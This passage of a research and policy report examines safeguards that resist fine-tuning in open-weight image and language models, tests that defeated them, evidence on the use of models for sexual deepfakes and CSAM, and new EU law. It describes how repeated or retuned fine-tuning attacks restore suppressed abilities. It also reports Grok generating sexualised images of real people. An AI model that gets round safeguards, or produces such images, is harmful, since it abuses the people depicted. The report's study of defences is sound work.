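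λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over different attacks. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. The second loss, L_retain, combines the usual training loss on harmless text with a penalty if the model's internal signals on that text drift from what they were before the training began.

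The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's own training loss, as Henderson and colleagues had done, the model learned to make the loss spike during the attacker's first few steps, but the attack then recovered and succeeded. They had more success training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word. The simulated attacker then made little progress at any point in its run.

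They subjected the result to up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and used a public set of multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on these questions. RMU, in the last column, is an earlier method that suppresses knowledge without training against attacks.

| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks |
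|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

On average, the attacks recovered almost everything that RMU had suppressed and very little of what TAR had. But TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 10.6 percentage points, from about 68% to 57%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model lost about a quarter of the ordinary knowledge that the test can detect, a loss few developers would accept in a model they want people to use.

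TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, a TAR-trained model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Its score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

### IMMA: a poor starting point for adaptation

In *IMMA*, Zheng and Yeh (2023) had already applied a similar two-loop design to Stable Diffusion. Some earlier tools protect an artist's pictures by adding faint noise, so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing, but every artist has to use such a tool before publishing anything. Zheng and Yeh wanted to put the burden on whoever releases the model.

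IMMA searches for weights from which a chosen concept is hard to learn. Its inner loop takes one step of adaptation towards the concept, and its outer loop changes the cross-attention weights so that the adapted model generates the concept less well. The inner loop proved essential. Without it, training the model to generate the concept badly made its images poor even after adaptation to other concepts.

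The main test used ten models, each with one object erased by ESD, which steers a model away from a concept's name. The team fine-tuned each model on 20 pictures of its erased object, then used a classifier to check 500 new images for that object. The recognition rate rose from 1.3% to 45.5% without IMMA but reached only 2.2% with it.

At a success rate of 45.5%, generating five pictures gives a 95% chance of at least one success. At 2.2%, the same chance requires 135 pictures, which would take about 11 minutes at five seconds per picture. Some objects were also much easier to relearn than average. A church still appeared in 11.8% of pictures, while a parachute never did.

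IMMA made the model considerably worse at generating other objects. The classifier recognised the other nine objects in 70.6% of pictures before IMMA and in 49.3% afterwards. Immunising a model against garbage trucks reduced recognition of the other objects from 63.8% to 25.5%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this damage and note that they mainly studied one concept at a time. Blocking many concepts might damage the model far more.

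Nudity was harder to suppress than objects. After relearning, the ESD model produced 60% less nudity than the original Stable Diffusion, and the model with IMMA produced 80% less. IMMA therefore roughly halved the nudity produced after relearning, rather than almost eliminating it.

Zheng and Yeh also tried to stop a model from learning particular things through personalisation, such as one person's car or motorbike. IMMA worked well against one personalisation method but less reliably against another, where two of the ten objects came out closer to the reference pictures with IMMA than without it. This approach would be a poor way to prevent NCII, because the developer would need pictures of each potential victim before releasing the model, and most victims are private individuals unknown to the developer.

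### ResAlign: keeping an erasure in place

Most people who fine-tune an image model are not trying to restore nudity, but their training can do so by accident, as it did with other erased concepts in the experiments by Suriyakumar and colleagues. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, designed ResAlign mainly for this problem. It minimises

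L_harmful(θ) + α R(θ) + β [L_harmful(θ_FT) − L_harmful(θ)]

The first term is low when the model is bad at reconstructing a set of inappropriate pictures. R keeps the model's noise estimates close to the original's on harmless prompts. The bracket compares the model before and after simulated fine-tuning (which produces the weights θ_FT), so it penalises any harmful ability the fine-tuning restores. The numbers α and β set how much the last two terms count.

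Like TAR, ResAlign needs a shortcut for working out how the original weights affect the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning usually takes few steps from a good starting point, so the result should stay nearby. ResAlign therefore treats θ_FT as the weights θ′ that minimise

L_FT(θ′) + (1/2γ) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

where L_FT is the loss on the new pictures and the second term keeps θ′ close to θ, more tightly if γ is small. The developer can then estimate the effect of changing θ from the end point alone, without storing every step. Training takes about an hour on one high-end processor.

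The method also varies the pictures, number of steps and training method in the simulated fine-tuning, and sometimes trains an adapter instead of the whole model. This variety accounts for most of the benefit. Without the bracketed term, nudity appeared in 22.7% of pictures after a test round of fine-tuning. Adding the term with one fixed simulation lowered this only to 18.3%. Varying the pictures lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the training settings as well lowered it to 1.9%.

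Li, Gu and colleagues compared ResAlign with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They fine-tuned each model on two ordinary image datasets, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB, then gave it prompts that tend to produce sexual content. The table shows how often a detector found such content. It also shows FID, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, measured before fine-tuning.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID |
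|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | not reported | not reported | 16.9 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.3 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 47.2 |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.2 |

*Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, by Pan, Gao and colleagues, describes an earlier defence against malicious fine-tuning, inspired by the way neural networks lose old abilities when they learn new ones. In this comparison, a version of that defence, LCFDSD-NG, held up no better than ordinary erasure and badly damaged image quality.

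ResAlign did far better than the others and reduced image quality only slightly, but harmless fine-tuning still weakened it considerably. Before fine-tuning, a user would need to generate about 2,100 pictures for a 95% chance of getting one with sexual content, which would take about three hours at five seconds each. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, 43 pictures would be enough, taking under four minutes. For AdvUnlearn, the number of pictures needed fell from 163 to 9. A company that fine-tunes a ResAlign model for its customers would see many fewer accidental nudes, but anyone who wanted one could still get it quickly.

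The results were better after personalisation with four methods, two of which the training had not simulated. At most 0.5% of pictures contained sexual content, and the models learned new dogs, art styles and faces almost as well as unprotected models. ResAlign also worked on other models, including SDXL and two popular community versions of it, where 4% to 9% of pictures showed sexual content after fine-tuning.

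A ResAlign model can therefore still learn a real person's face, so its protection against NCII depends entirely on sexual content staying suppressed. Li, Gu and colleagues tested that suppression with general prompts and did not report whether the model would produce nude images of a person it had just learned to depict.

Every model produced more sexual content as the share of sexual images in the fine-tuning data grew. Most of the earlier methods approached the level of the original Stable Diffusion once a fifth of the data was unsafe, while ResAlign stayed well below it.

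Other teams have worked on the same problem in image models. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) aims to stop a model from relearning erased concepts, and *GIFT* (2025) aims to block malicious fine-tuning while preserving safe concepts. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a method that resists one relearning attack better than earlier methods and preserves more of the model's general ability, but this result does not show that the unlearning is irreversible.

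### The developer needs something to train on

A simulated attack needs the kind of data that a real attacker would use. IMMA used pictures of the concept, and ResAlign used sexual images paired with prompts. A developer could not lawfully do the same for CSAM, a limit that also applies to erasure methods that train on pictures. The developer would probably have to block the relearning of a component, such as nudity, instead.

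A model that resisted relearning nudity would be harder to fine-tune to produce either kind of prohibited content. But fine-tuning directly on illegal images would teach the model a combination that the simulated attacks had not included, and ResAlign's results suggest that resistance depends heavily on how varied those attacks are. It is unknown whether resistance to relearning nudity would carry over to CSAM, and few people could lawfully test this.

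### Making the prohibited task slow to learn

IMMA showed that a model could be made harder to adapt, but did not show when this is possible or how to measure it. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure from optimisation theory.

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights downhill on a surface whose height is the error on the new task. If the surface is shaped like a round bowl, the slope points straight at the bottom and a few steps get there. If it is a long, narrow ravine, the steep walls force the steps to be short, and the walk along the gently sloping floor takes a very long time. The condition number κ measures how narrow the ravine is:

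κ = σ_max / σ_min

Here σ_max and σ_min are the surface's curvature in its most curved and least curved directions. (Formally, they are the largest and smallest singular values of the Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives.) For a bowl-shaped surface and steps of a suitable fixed size,

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖w₀ − w*‖²

where w₀ is the starting point, w_t the weights after t steps and w* the best possible weights. Each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/κ of the error, which is measured here as squared distance. To guarantee that the error falls a hundredfold, t has to be large enough that (1 − 1/κ)^t is no more than 0.01. This takes 44 steps when κ is 10, 459 when it is 100 and 4,603 when it is 1,000. The number of steps grows almost in proportion to κ.

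To immunise a model, the developer raises κ for the harmful task without raising it for useful ones. Zheng, Bai and colleagues add a term to the training loss for each aim and keep the usual loss, which maintains the model's performance on its original task.

It is not always possible to choose weights that slow harmful fine-tuning and speed up harmless fine-tuning. In the simple case analysed, it depends on whether the harmful and harmless data vary in the same directions. If the main directions line up perfectly, no choice of weights can do both. That is discouraging for images, because nude and clothed people share most of their visual features, though the analysis does not cover image generators.

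The team tested the idea on house prices, handwritten digits and image classifiers. In one digit experiment, the "harmful" task was recognising one digit and the useful task was recognising another, and immunisation succeeded for all 90 pairs. In the two image classifiers, κ for the harmful task rose by a factor of 2.4 to 21. Accuracy on the original task fell by 3 to 6 points in the smaller network and rose slightly in the larger one.

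If the attacker's time grew in proportion to κ, even the best of these results would turn one hour of fine-tuning into 21. That would be a nuisance, but still far less work than training a model from scratch.

### Why the guarantee is weaker in practice

The formula gives an upper limit on the attacker's remaining error. This guarantees a minimum speed for fine-tuning, but a defender needs to guarantee a maximum. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a large condition number as necessary but not sufficient for slow training.

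For example, a surface with curvature 1,000 in one direction and 1 in the other has a κ of 1,000. If the starting point is off only in the steep direction, a single step of the right size reaches the bottom, though the formula would have allowed for thousands.

It also assumes that the loss surface is a single smooth bowl, but the loss surfaces of deep networks are much more irregular. Zheng, Bai and colleagues further assume that the attacker trains only a final linear layer. Someone with the weights can change all of them, including those that the immunisation depends on. The researchers acknowledge this gap and rely on experiments to bridge it.

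The number of steps also depends on the optimiser, the rule that sets each step. The figures above are for plain gradient descent, which goes straight downhill. In the standard theory, the best momentum methods need a number of steps that grows with the square root of κ, so around 150 instead of 4,603. Newton's method, which corrects for curvature, reaches the bottom of a perfect bowl in one step whatever κ is. It is impractical for large networks, but common optimisers such as Adam rescale their steps, which sometimes has part of the same effect.

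Nguyen and colleagues try to repair the theory for language models. They derive a lower limit on the remaining error, which is what a defender needs, although they too assume a bowl-shaped surface and plain gradient descent. The result depends both on κ and on the gradient, meaning how steep the surface is where the attacker stands. A small step of length ρ lowers the harmful loss L_H by about

ρ ‖∇L_H(θ)‖

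so a model that sits on a plateau, where the gradient is small, gives the attacker little progress per step. Their method, BECON, trains for a plateau and a large condition number together. The two complement each other, since high curvature in some direction limits how large a step the attacker can safely take, and the plateau limits what each step achieves.

BECON estimates curvature from the gradients of small batches of text, because computing it exactly is not feasible in a large model. Nguyen and colleagues report that BECON resisted harmful fine-tuning and the relearning of removed knowledge while mostly preserving the model's usefulness.

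ResAlign uses a different method but also favours weights around which the harmful loss is flat, so that a small move in any direction changes it little. Li, Gu and colleagues calculate that penalising regained ability is roughly the same as penalising the total curvature of the harmful loss around the released weights. This may explain why ResAlign copes well with harmless fine-tuning, which moves the weights in directions that have little to do with nudity. But an attacker deliberately moves them in directions that reduce the harmful loss, and can continue until they leave the flat region.

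### When another team repeats the test

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the original fine-tuning attacks on the released TAR model. They used the same code and settings, but ran each attack five times with different random choices. Originally, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had partly succeeded, with a biosecurity score of about 45%. In its best new run, each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's.

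The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so they were valid measurements, but each was only one result from a wide range. This variation matters because an attacker can try again. An attack that works one time in five has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries. Averages over different attacks can also mislead, since an attacker needs only one that works. By Qi and colleagues' count, 20 of the 28 attacks in an earlier version of the TAR paper used the same dataset and differed only in their settings.

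RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal response to harmful requests towards random noise, had similar weaknesses. Small changes to the training schedule or a switch to widely used training software also made attacks on TAR succeed more reliably. An earlier TAR model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when the questions were put in its usual chat format. The newer version no longer had that problem but was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

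TAR's resistance seems to come partly from brief instability at the start of fine-tuning, which wrecks the model before it can relearn anything. If so, TAR protects against careless attackers more than careful ones. The prohibited knowledge also came back when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on text that TAR was meant to preserve. That text should not have taught the model the prohibited knowledge, so TAR had probably hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Erased celebrities' faces similarly returned after training on other people.

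Tamirisa and colleagues have since narrowed their claims. According to Qi and colleagues, the earlier version of the paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The later version claims resistance to hundreds and acknowledges weakness against adapters and some unusual settings. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that a developer can fix such gaps by adding the successful attack to the simulated ones. That is reasonable for known attacks, but a developer cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

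Qi and colleagues accept that such safeguards may make attacks harder in some cases, and that protection against accidental damage would be useful in itself. They object to claims that are broader than the tests behind them. They point to the ratings for household safes, one of which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could make a similarly specific claim about an image model, such as that an erasure survives a given amount of fine-tuning on pictures without nudity.

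ResAlign's tests already support a modest claim of that kind. Li, Gu and colleagues tried several optimisers and a wide range of training settings, and sexual content stayed below 7% throughout. But their main results are averages over three runs, which give little information about the worst run. A rating for malicious fine-tuning would need tests by people trying hard to break the safeguard, because an attacker chooses the data and can repeat the attempt.

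### Tampering without training

A safeguard that resisted all fine-tuning could still fail in other ways. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested three open-weight language models, including one with a "self-destructive" safeguard and one that had learned safe behaviour during its original training. Manipulating the models' prompts or internal signals, without any training, substantially increased their rate of harmful responses. Such manipulation takes fewer resources than fine-tuning, so an attacker would probably try it first.

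Tamirisa and colleagues limited their work on TAR to fine-tuning and left prompts for later. But a person with the weights can use any method of attack, so a developer who reports only resistance to fine-tuning has not shown that the model is hard to misuse. The paper recommends testing the model before release against attacks through prompts, internal signals and weights.

The same probably applies to image models, although the paper did not test any. Half-finished pictures and inputs found by targeted search brought back erased concepts without changing any weights. An image safeguard would have to withstand both those probes and fine-tuning in the same model, without losing too much image quality.

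### The ceiling

Even if these methods worked perfectly, someone with suitable pictures and enough computing power could still teach a model the ability from scratch, as happened with Sprigatito. Li, Gu and colleagues call complete resistance to harmful data "inherently difficult-if not impossible", because diffusion models are good at learning new concepts from a few examples. A developer cannot easily remove this capacity for learning, which also makes the model worth personalising.

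Tamirisa and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker will not spend a large fraction of the cost of the original training. A safeguard could add at most roughly the full cost of that training to an attack, and Creţu and colleagues set this as the target for open-weight models.

Current methods fall far short of that. TAR's tests mostly used 500 steps of fine-tuning, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models resisted about 10,000. Leaving knowledge out therefore worked better than training a finished model not to relearn it, though the tests are not directly comparable. For images, filtering gave much less protection, and a developer may have to work on the finished model.

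Counting steps also leaves out part of what an attack requires. An attacker needs pictures, computing time and enough skill to keep a difficult training run from failing. Several of these safeguards seem to work mainly by raising the skill required. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this barrier will shrink as AI systems take over the engineering. An attacker with such help would mostly have to pay for computing, which costs little for image models.

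Casper and colleagues treat the protection of open-weight models as largely unsolved. The open problems they list include training data, training methods, evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Developers of open models face more kinds of attack than providers of closed ones do, and have fewer well-studied defences. They also find it hard to learn how far copies of a model have spread or what people do with them, so even if a safeguard clearly made attacks harder in the laboratory, its effect on misuse might be impossible to measure.

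## Do imperfect safeguards reduce misuse of open models?

Imperfect safeguards probably stop some people, mainly those with little skill or patience. It is less clear that they reduce the total amount of prohibited content, because users can switch to a less guarded model. After Stability AI filtered sexual images out of Stable Diffusion 2's training data, people who wanted sexual pictures mostly ignored that version and used others. Sites for sharing modified models also matter a great deal, because one person's adapter can serve thousands of users who could not have made it.

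### The models behind sexual AI video

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, tried to find out which open-weight models people use to make sexual videos. They counted sexual content of any kind because they had legal and ethical reasons not to search for NCII, assuming that a model popular for one is popular for the other.

They chose ten families of video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month, and searched for each name in six large discussion forums, three of them devoted to sexual content. They also searched a site that hosts modified models, an archive of that site, and the videos users had posted on the site.

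Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together accounted for 86% of the hits in the sexual forums. Wan alone accounted for 62% of the modified models for sexual content and 94% of the sexual videos.

But Wan also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos, so people may misuse it most because they use it most. To allow for this, the team divided each model's share of sexual hits by its share of other hits. A result above one means the model is more popular for sexual content than for other content. Wan's ratio was 2.5 in the forums, 1.5 among modified models and 1.04 among videos. Kamachee and colleagues also describe Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately used for sexual content, but each had a ratio above one in only one of the places where the team had data.

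The counts are also rough, because people may mention a model without having used it, and a search for a name as short as "Wan" probably picks up some unrelated text.

### What the developers reported

The team then read what the ten developers had published about their safeguards. Alibaba wrote one sentence about scoring its training data and filtering out inappropriate content. The developers of the other three models the team singled out did not mention filtering. None of the ten reported adding safeguards after training, such as unlearning, releasing their model gradually, or testing what it could do after fine-tuning. Five banned NCII in their licences, but they can hardly enforce that ban on a downloaded copy.

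The developers of less misused models had reported little more. Genmo's Mochi 1 accounted for 14% of the non-sexual modified models but less than 1% of the sexual ones, and Genmo had described no safeguards either. Only Nvidia had described its testing for sexual content and CSAM in detail, for its model Cosmos. Cosmos hardly appeared in the sexual forums, but its share of the sexual modified models (3.0%) was only slightly below its share of the others (3.7%).

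Some developers may have done more than they reported. The team asked all ten for details, but only CogVideoX's developers replied, saying briefly that they had done some filtering and testing without describing it. With so little information, the video data cannot show whether people chose Wan because its safeguards were weak or because its videos were good.

### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

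Image models provide a better test, because one company changed its approach between versions. Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion models, released in August 2022, on web data that included a good deal of pornography. Within months, online communities were sharing versions specialised for sexual content. Personalisation tools then widened the range of possible victims from celebrities to anyone with a few photographs online.

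For Stable Diffusion 2, released that November, the company filtered adult images out of the training data. Users complained. Kamachee and colleagues think the company went back to training on sexual content with its next model, SDXL, though SDXL's technical report does not discuss this. The researchers counted the modified versions of each model on the hosting site. The last column is calculated from the ratios they give.

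| Model | Adult images filtered out | Sexual modified versions | Sexual versions per 100 others | Other modified versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | no | 37,075 | 49 | about 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | yes | 186 | 20 | about 900 |
| SDXL | not stated | 19,015 | 69 | about 28,000 |

Stable Diffusion 2 has 99.5% fewer sexual versions than its predecessor, but it also has about 99% fewer versions of every other kind, so the people who modify models had largely abandoned it. Sexual versions fell by about 60% relative to the others, which is probably a fairer estimate of the filter's effect. Even that estimate is uncertain. Kamachee and colleagues note that changes in the model's design and in users' preferences may have contributed to the drop. Some users also wrote at the time that people had given up on the model because of the filter, in which case the filter drove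 away other uses too.

Even an incomplete filter had this effect. Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce nudity, and users could have fine-tuned it to produce more, but few had reason to while version 1 was available. Kamachee and colleagues searched the hosting site for sexual images and found more than 179,000 hits for version 1, at least 300,000 for SDXL and 128 for version 2. The filter clearly affected which model people used, but there is no sign that it reduced how much sexual content they made.

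### One adapter, thousands of downloads

A safeguard that makes fine-tuning harder affects only the people who fine-tune models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) showed that there are few of them relative to downloads. It found 34,439 models on one hosting site that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity, four fifths of them LoRA adapters. People downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

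2,804 users had uploaded them, an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader. One user had uploaded 975 models, while about half had uploaded just one. Downloads don't measure how many people used the models or how many images they made, since one person may download many models and a single model can produce any number of images.

Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled about 2,000 models of real people from two hosting sites and found that 96% depicted women. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 46 depicted people who work in film or television, 25 musicians, 14 performers in adult films and 13 internet personalities. Some targets were barely public figures, including a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The researchers did not generate any images, so they could not say how often people used the models for NCII. About 15% of the celebrity models were tagged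 "sexy" and far fewer had an explicit tag, but uploaders had reason to hide a purpose that the site prohibited.

The number of new celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released the first version of its image generator Flux. By December, 44% of the new Flux adapters on the site depicted an identifiable person. Flux was better than earlier open models and cheap to adapt, which supports the view that people misuse a model because it is good.

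People who cannot make an adapter can also ask someone else to. On one hosting site, 86% of requests for deepfakes involved adapters, according to research reported in Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) traced a single operation with 668 models on three sites and 914 completed commissions. A tamper-resistant safeguard would have to stop people like these, who have practice and a financial motive, because beginners could otherwise download what they had made.

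### When hosting sites changed their rules

Because so many users depend on shared files, the sites that host them can affect misuse without changing the models. Until 2025, the sites' rules had a large gap. The site with the celebrity models prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit an adapter that could make them, as long as the sample images were innocent. The other site that Hawkins and colleagues examined required the consent of anyone depicted, yet they found nearly 200 models of real people there with no mention of consent.

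The first site was much better at enforcing another rule, its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to produce them. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing five to ten a month. Stricter enforcement probably explains part of the difference, though people who share illegal models also have more reason to avoid a public site.

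The larger change came in May 2025, when the site banned all models of real people, mainly because of pressure from payment processors, though it also cited new laws. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a second hosting site restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same financial pressure.

Users saved many of the files. Wang and colleagues observed that on 24 April 2025, the day after the first site tightened its rules, large numbers of files were suddenly transferred to an archive with no content policy. After the May ban, an organised group uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to another large site. Kamachee and colleagues report that this site left some of them up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Biometric Update reports that old requests for deepfakes remained visible on the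 site that introduced the ban.

By May 2026, a survey of eight hosting sites by Wang and colleagues had found 23,947 models advertised for a purpose that at least one site prohibits or restricts, counting every version and copy separately. About 12% were still available after a ban on their original site. Three quarters were for sexual content, much of which may be lawful, and only 935 were for depicting real people.

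That last number is far below the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found on a single site before the ban. Part of the gap must come from the methods, since Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with a certain tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for keywords and classified the results with an AI model. The 5,000 rescued models are also only about a seventh of the earlier total. So the ban probably made models of real people harder to find, though a determined person could still find one. We don't know how many private copies people kept or whether they made fewer images.

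### Would users simply go elsewhere?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that small obstacles reduce harm across a whole population even if determined people get past them. Their main example is online piracy. They cite research that found that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. They therefore reject the main objection to safeguards on open models, which is that one careful developer achieves little while a careless one offers an alternative. They call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

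The comparison supports rules for hosting sites better than it supports safeguards inside a model, because the search engines made pirated files harder to find without changing them. Piracy also has a close legal substitute, since someone who can't find a free film can pay for it. Someone who wants a nude picture of a classmate has no lawful option, and may try harder or give up.

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early releases have lasting effects, because users build tools and habits around the first good model and later developers copy its standards. Stable Diffusion is a fair example, since people kept using models trained on unfiltered data long after cleaner datasets existed. Its history also suggests that safeguards do the most good on a model clearly better than anything already available. Users could ignore Stable Diffusion 2 because they already had version 1, but if the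 first powerful open model had been filtered, they would have had to fine-tune it or wait for a competitor.

The most direct test of substitution concerns forums rather than models. In April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against non-consensual intimate images, and one of the largest deepfake sites closed a week later. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed three other forums for 48 weeks. For each, they used activity in other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without these events. Actual deepfake activity rose above the estimate on all three forums and stayed above it.

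More people seem to have moved to other sites than stopped posting, but the study's evidence is not conclusive. On one forum the rise had begun before the bill passed. The researchers found no evidence that any forum was removing material, so they measured the effect of an expected law and a site's closure, without active enforcement. They also did not estimate what users would have posted on the closed site, so the total across all sites could have risen or fallen.

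### Who gives up and who does not

The effect of a small obstacle depends on who faces it. Kamachee and colleagues note that many people who make NCII are teenagers with few technical skills, who may well stop if the first tool they try refuses. Reports from victims suggest that easy-to-use tools are spreading. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The reports include images edited without AI.

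Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) report that many of the AI-generated CSAM images they see are made with powerful hardware and complex methods that can take months to learn. A safeguard that adds a day of work would probably make little difference to people who use these methods. But not all offenders need these skills. The analysts also found subscription services that let customers generate images from ready-made models of particular children, some of them known abuse victims.

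The IWF's counts show how quickly offenders take up new open models. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that 3,443 of these were videos, up from 13 the year before. Its two-year total implies that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. Analysts say that offenders adopted several new open-source video models as soon as they came out, and may have switched from still images to video. Still images increased again in the first half of 2026.

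These counts cover what analysts found and judged criminal under UK law, not everything offenders made, and they depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that the same child may appear in many images. AI-generated pictures were only 1% of the abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. The counts also don't identify which model made each image, so they can't show whether a model with better safeguards would have led to fewer images.

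### A closed model with permissive settings

Kamachee and colleagues describe Grok's video generator as fairly unusual among the leading closed models because its developer, xAI, deliberately allowed sexual videos. In data they collected in November 2025, Grok accounted for 12.7% of the hits in the sexual forums but a higher share in the other forums.

A few weeks later, users began using Grok's image-editing feature to undress or sexualise people in photographs. One researcher counted 7,751 sexualised images in an hour on 8 January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for the feature's first 11 days averages more than 11,000 an hour, so the two counts must have used different definitions or samples. Users did not need an adapter, a powerful computer or any skill to make them.

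The authorities that responded included French prosecutors, UK regulators and 37 attorneys general, according to Biometric Update. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. The social network X, where much of this happened, then limited some of the sexual deepfakes, but NBC News reported in January that Grok would still make the images. It is unclear how far the total number of deepfakes fell.

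OpenAI had made different choices with DALL-E 2, a closed image generator released in April 2022. It filtered sexual images from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, checked the generated images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual intimate images of particular people on a large scale. xAI could likewise have tightened Grok's settings for every user at once.

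## What do current laws forbid: a capability, a purpose or a use?

The main laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States mostly forbid purposes and uses, and do not ban an image model merely because it can produce CSAM or NCII. The EU comes closest to such a ban, because since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited the release of AI systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The UK targets tools made or adapted for abuse. US federal law mainly punishes people who make CSAM or publish NCII, though some states also restrict the tools.

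### The EU's two tests for providers

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing them in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other covers AI systems that generate or alter CSAM. It uses the definition in a 2011 directive, which includes realistic images of children who do not exist.

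Taken alone, these two clauses would ban nearly every capable image generator. A further paragraph, Article 5(1a), narrows them. It sets separate conditions for providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service, and for deployers, who use one. A provider breaks the law in either of two cases:

1. Generating the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without a significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

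The first test is aimed at nudification sites, which offer to digitally undress the person in a photograph. A service that makes intimate pictures of consenting adults can still be legal, but recital 12 of the regulation says its provider should have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person depicted. (Recitals are introductory text that helps courts interpret a law but does not bind them.) A tick box would hardly be enough, because it records only the user's claim that the person consented.

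Köver (2026) points out in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the second test also covers general image generators and chatbots. A system's capability matters here but does not by itself make it illegal. Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. A company can therefore build and study a capable model, and the ban applies only once it releases a system.

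EU law is moving towards regulating what technology can create, but a provider may still release a very capable system if its safeguards are good enough. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a commentary published on a Swedish digital-rights site, therefore overstates how far the law goes when it finds it most remarkable that the EU now regulates what technology can create as well as what people may spread.

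The regulation does not specify the success rate at which an outcome becomes "reproducible". If a generator produced a prohibited image in one attempt out of four, that outcome would surely qualify, but it might not if the rate were one in ten thousand, even though a user who kept trying could still get the image.

### Images outside the ban

The ban on intimate material covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. It excludes cartoons, depictions of physically impossible bodies and nudes of people who do not exist. It also excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, so it generally does not cover a fake picture of a real woman in a bikini. Some of the sexualised images people made with Grok would probably have been legal under this rule.

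The ban covers altering an existing intimate picture only if the change exposes more of the body or alters the nature of the sexual activity, so it does not cover brightening the picture or replacing its background. Medical uses are allowed with the patient's consent, and in some cases without it, such as an emergency in which the patient cannot consent.

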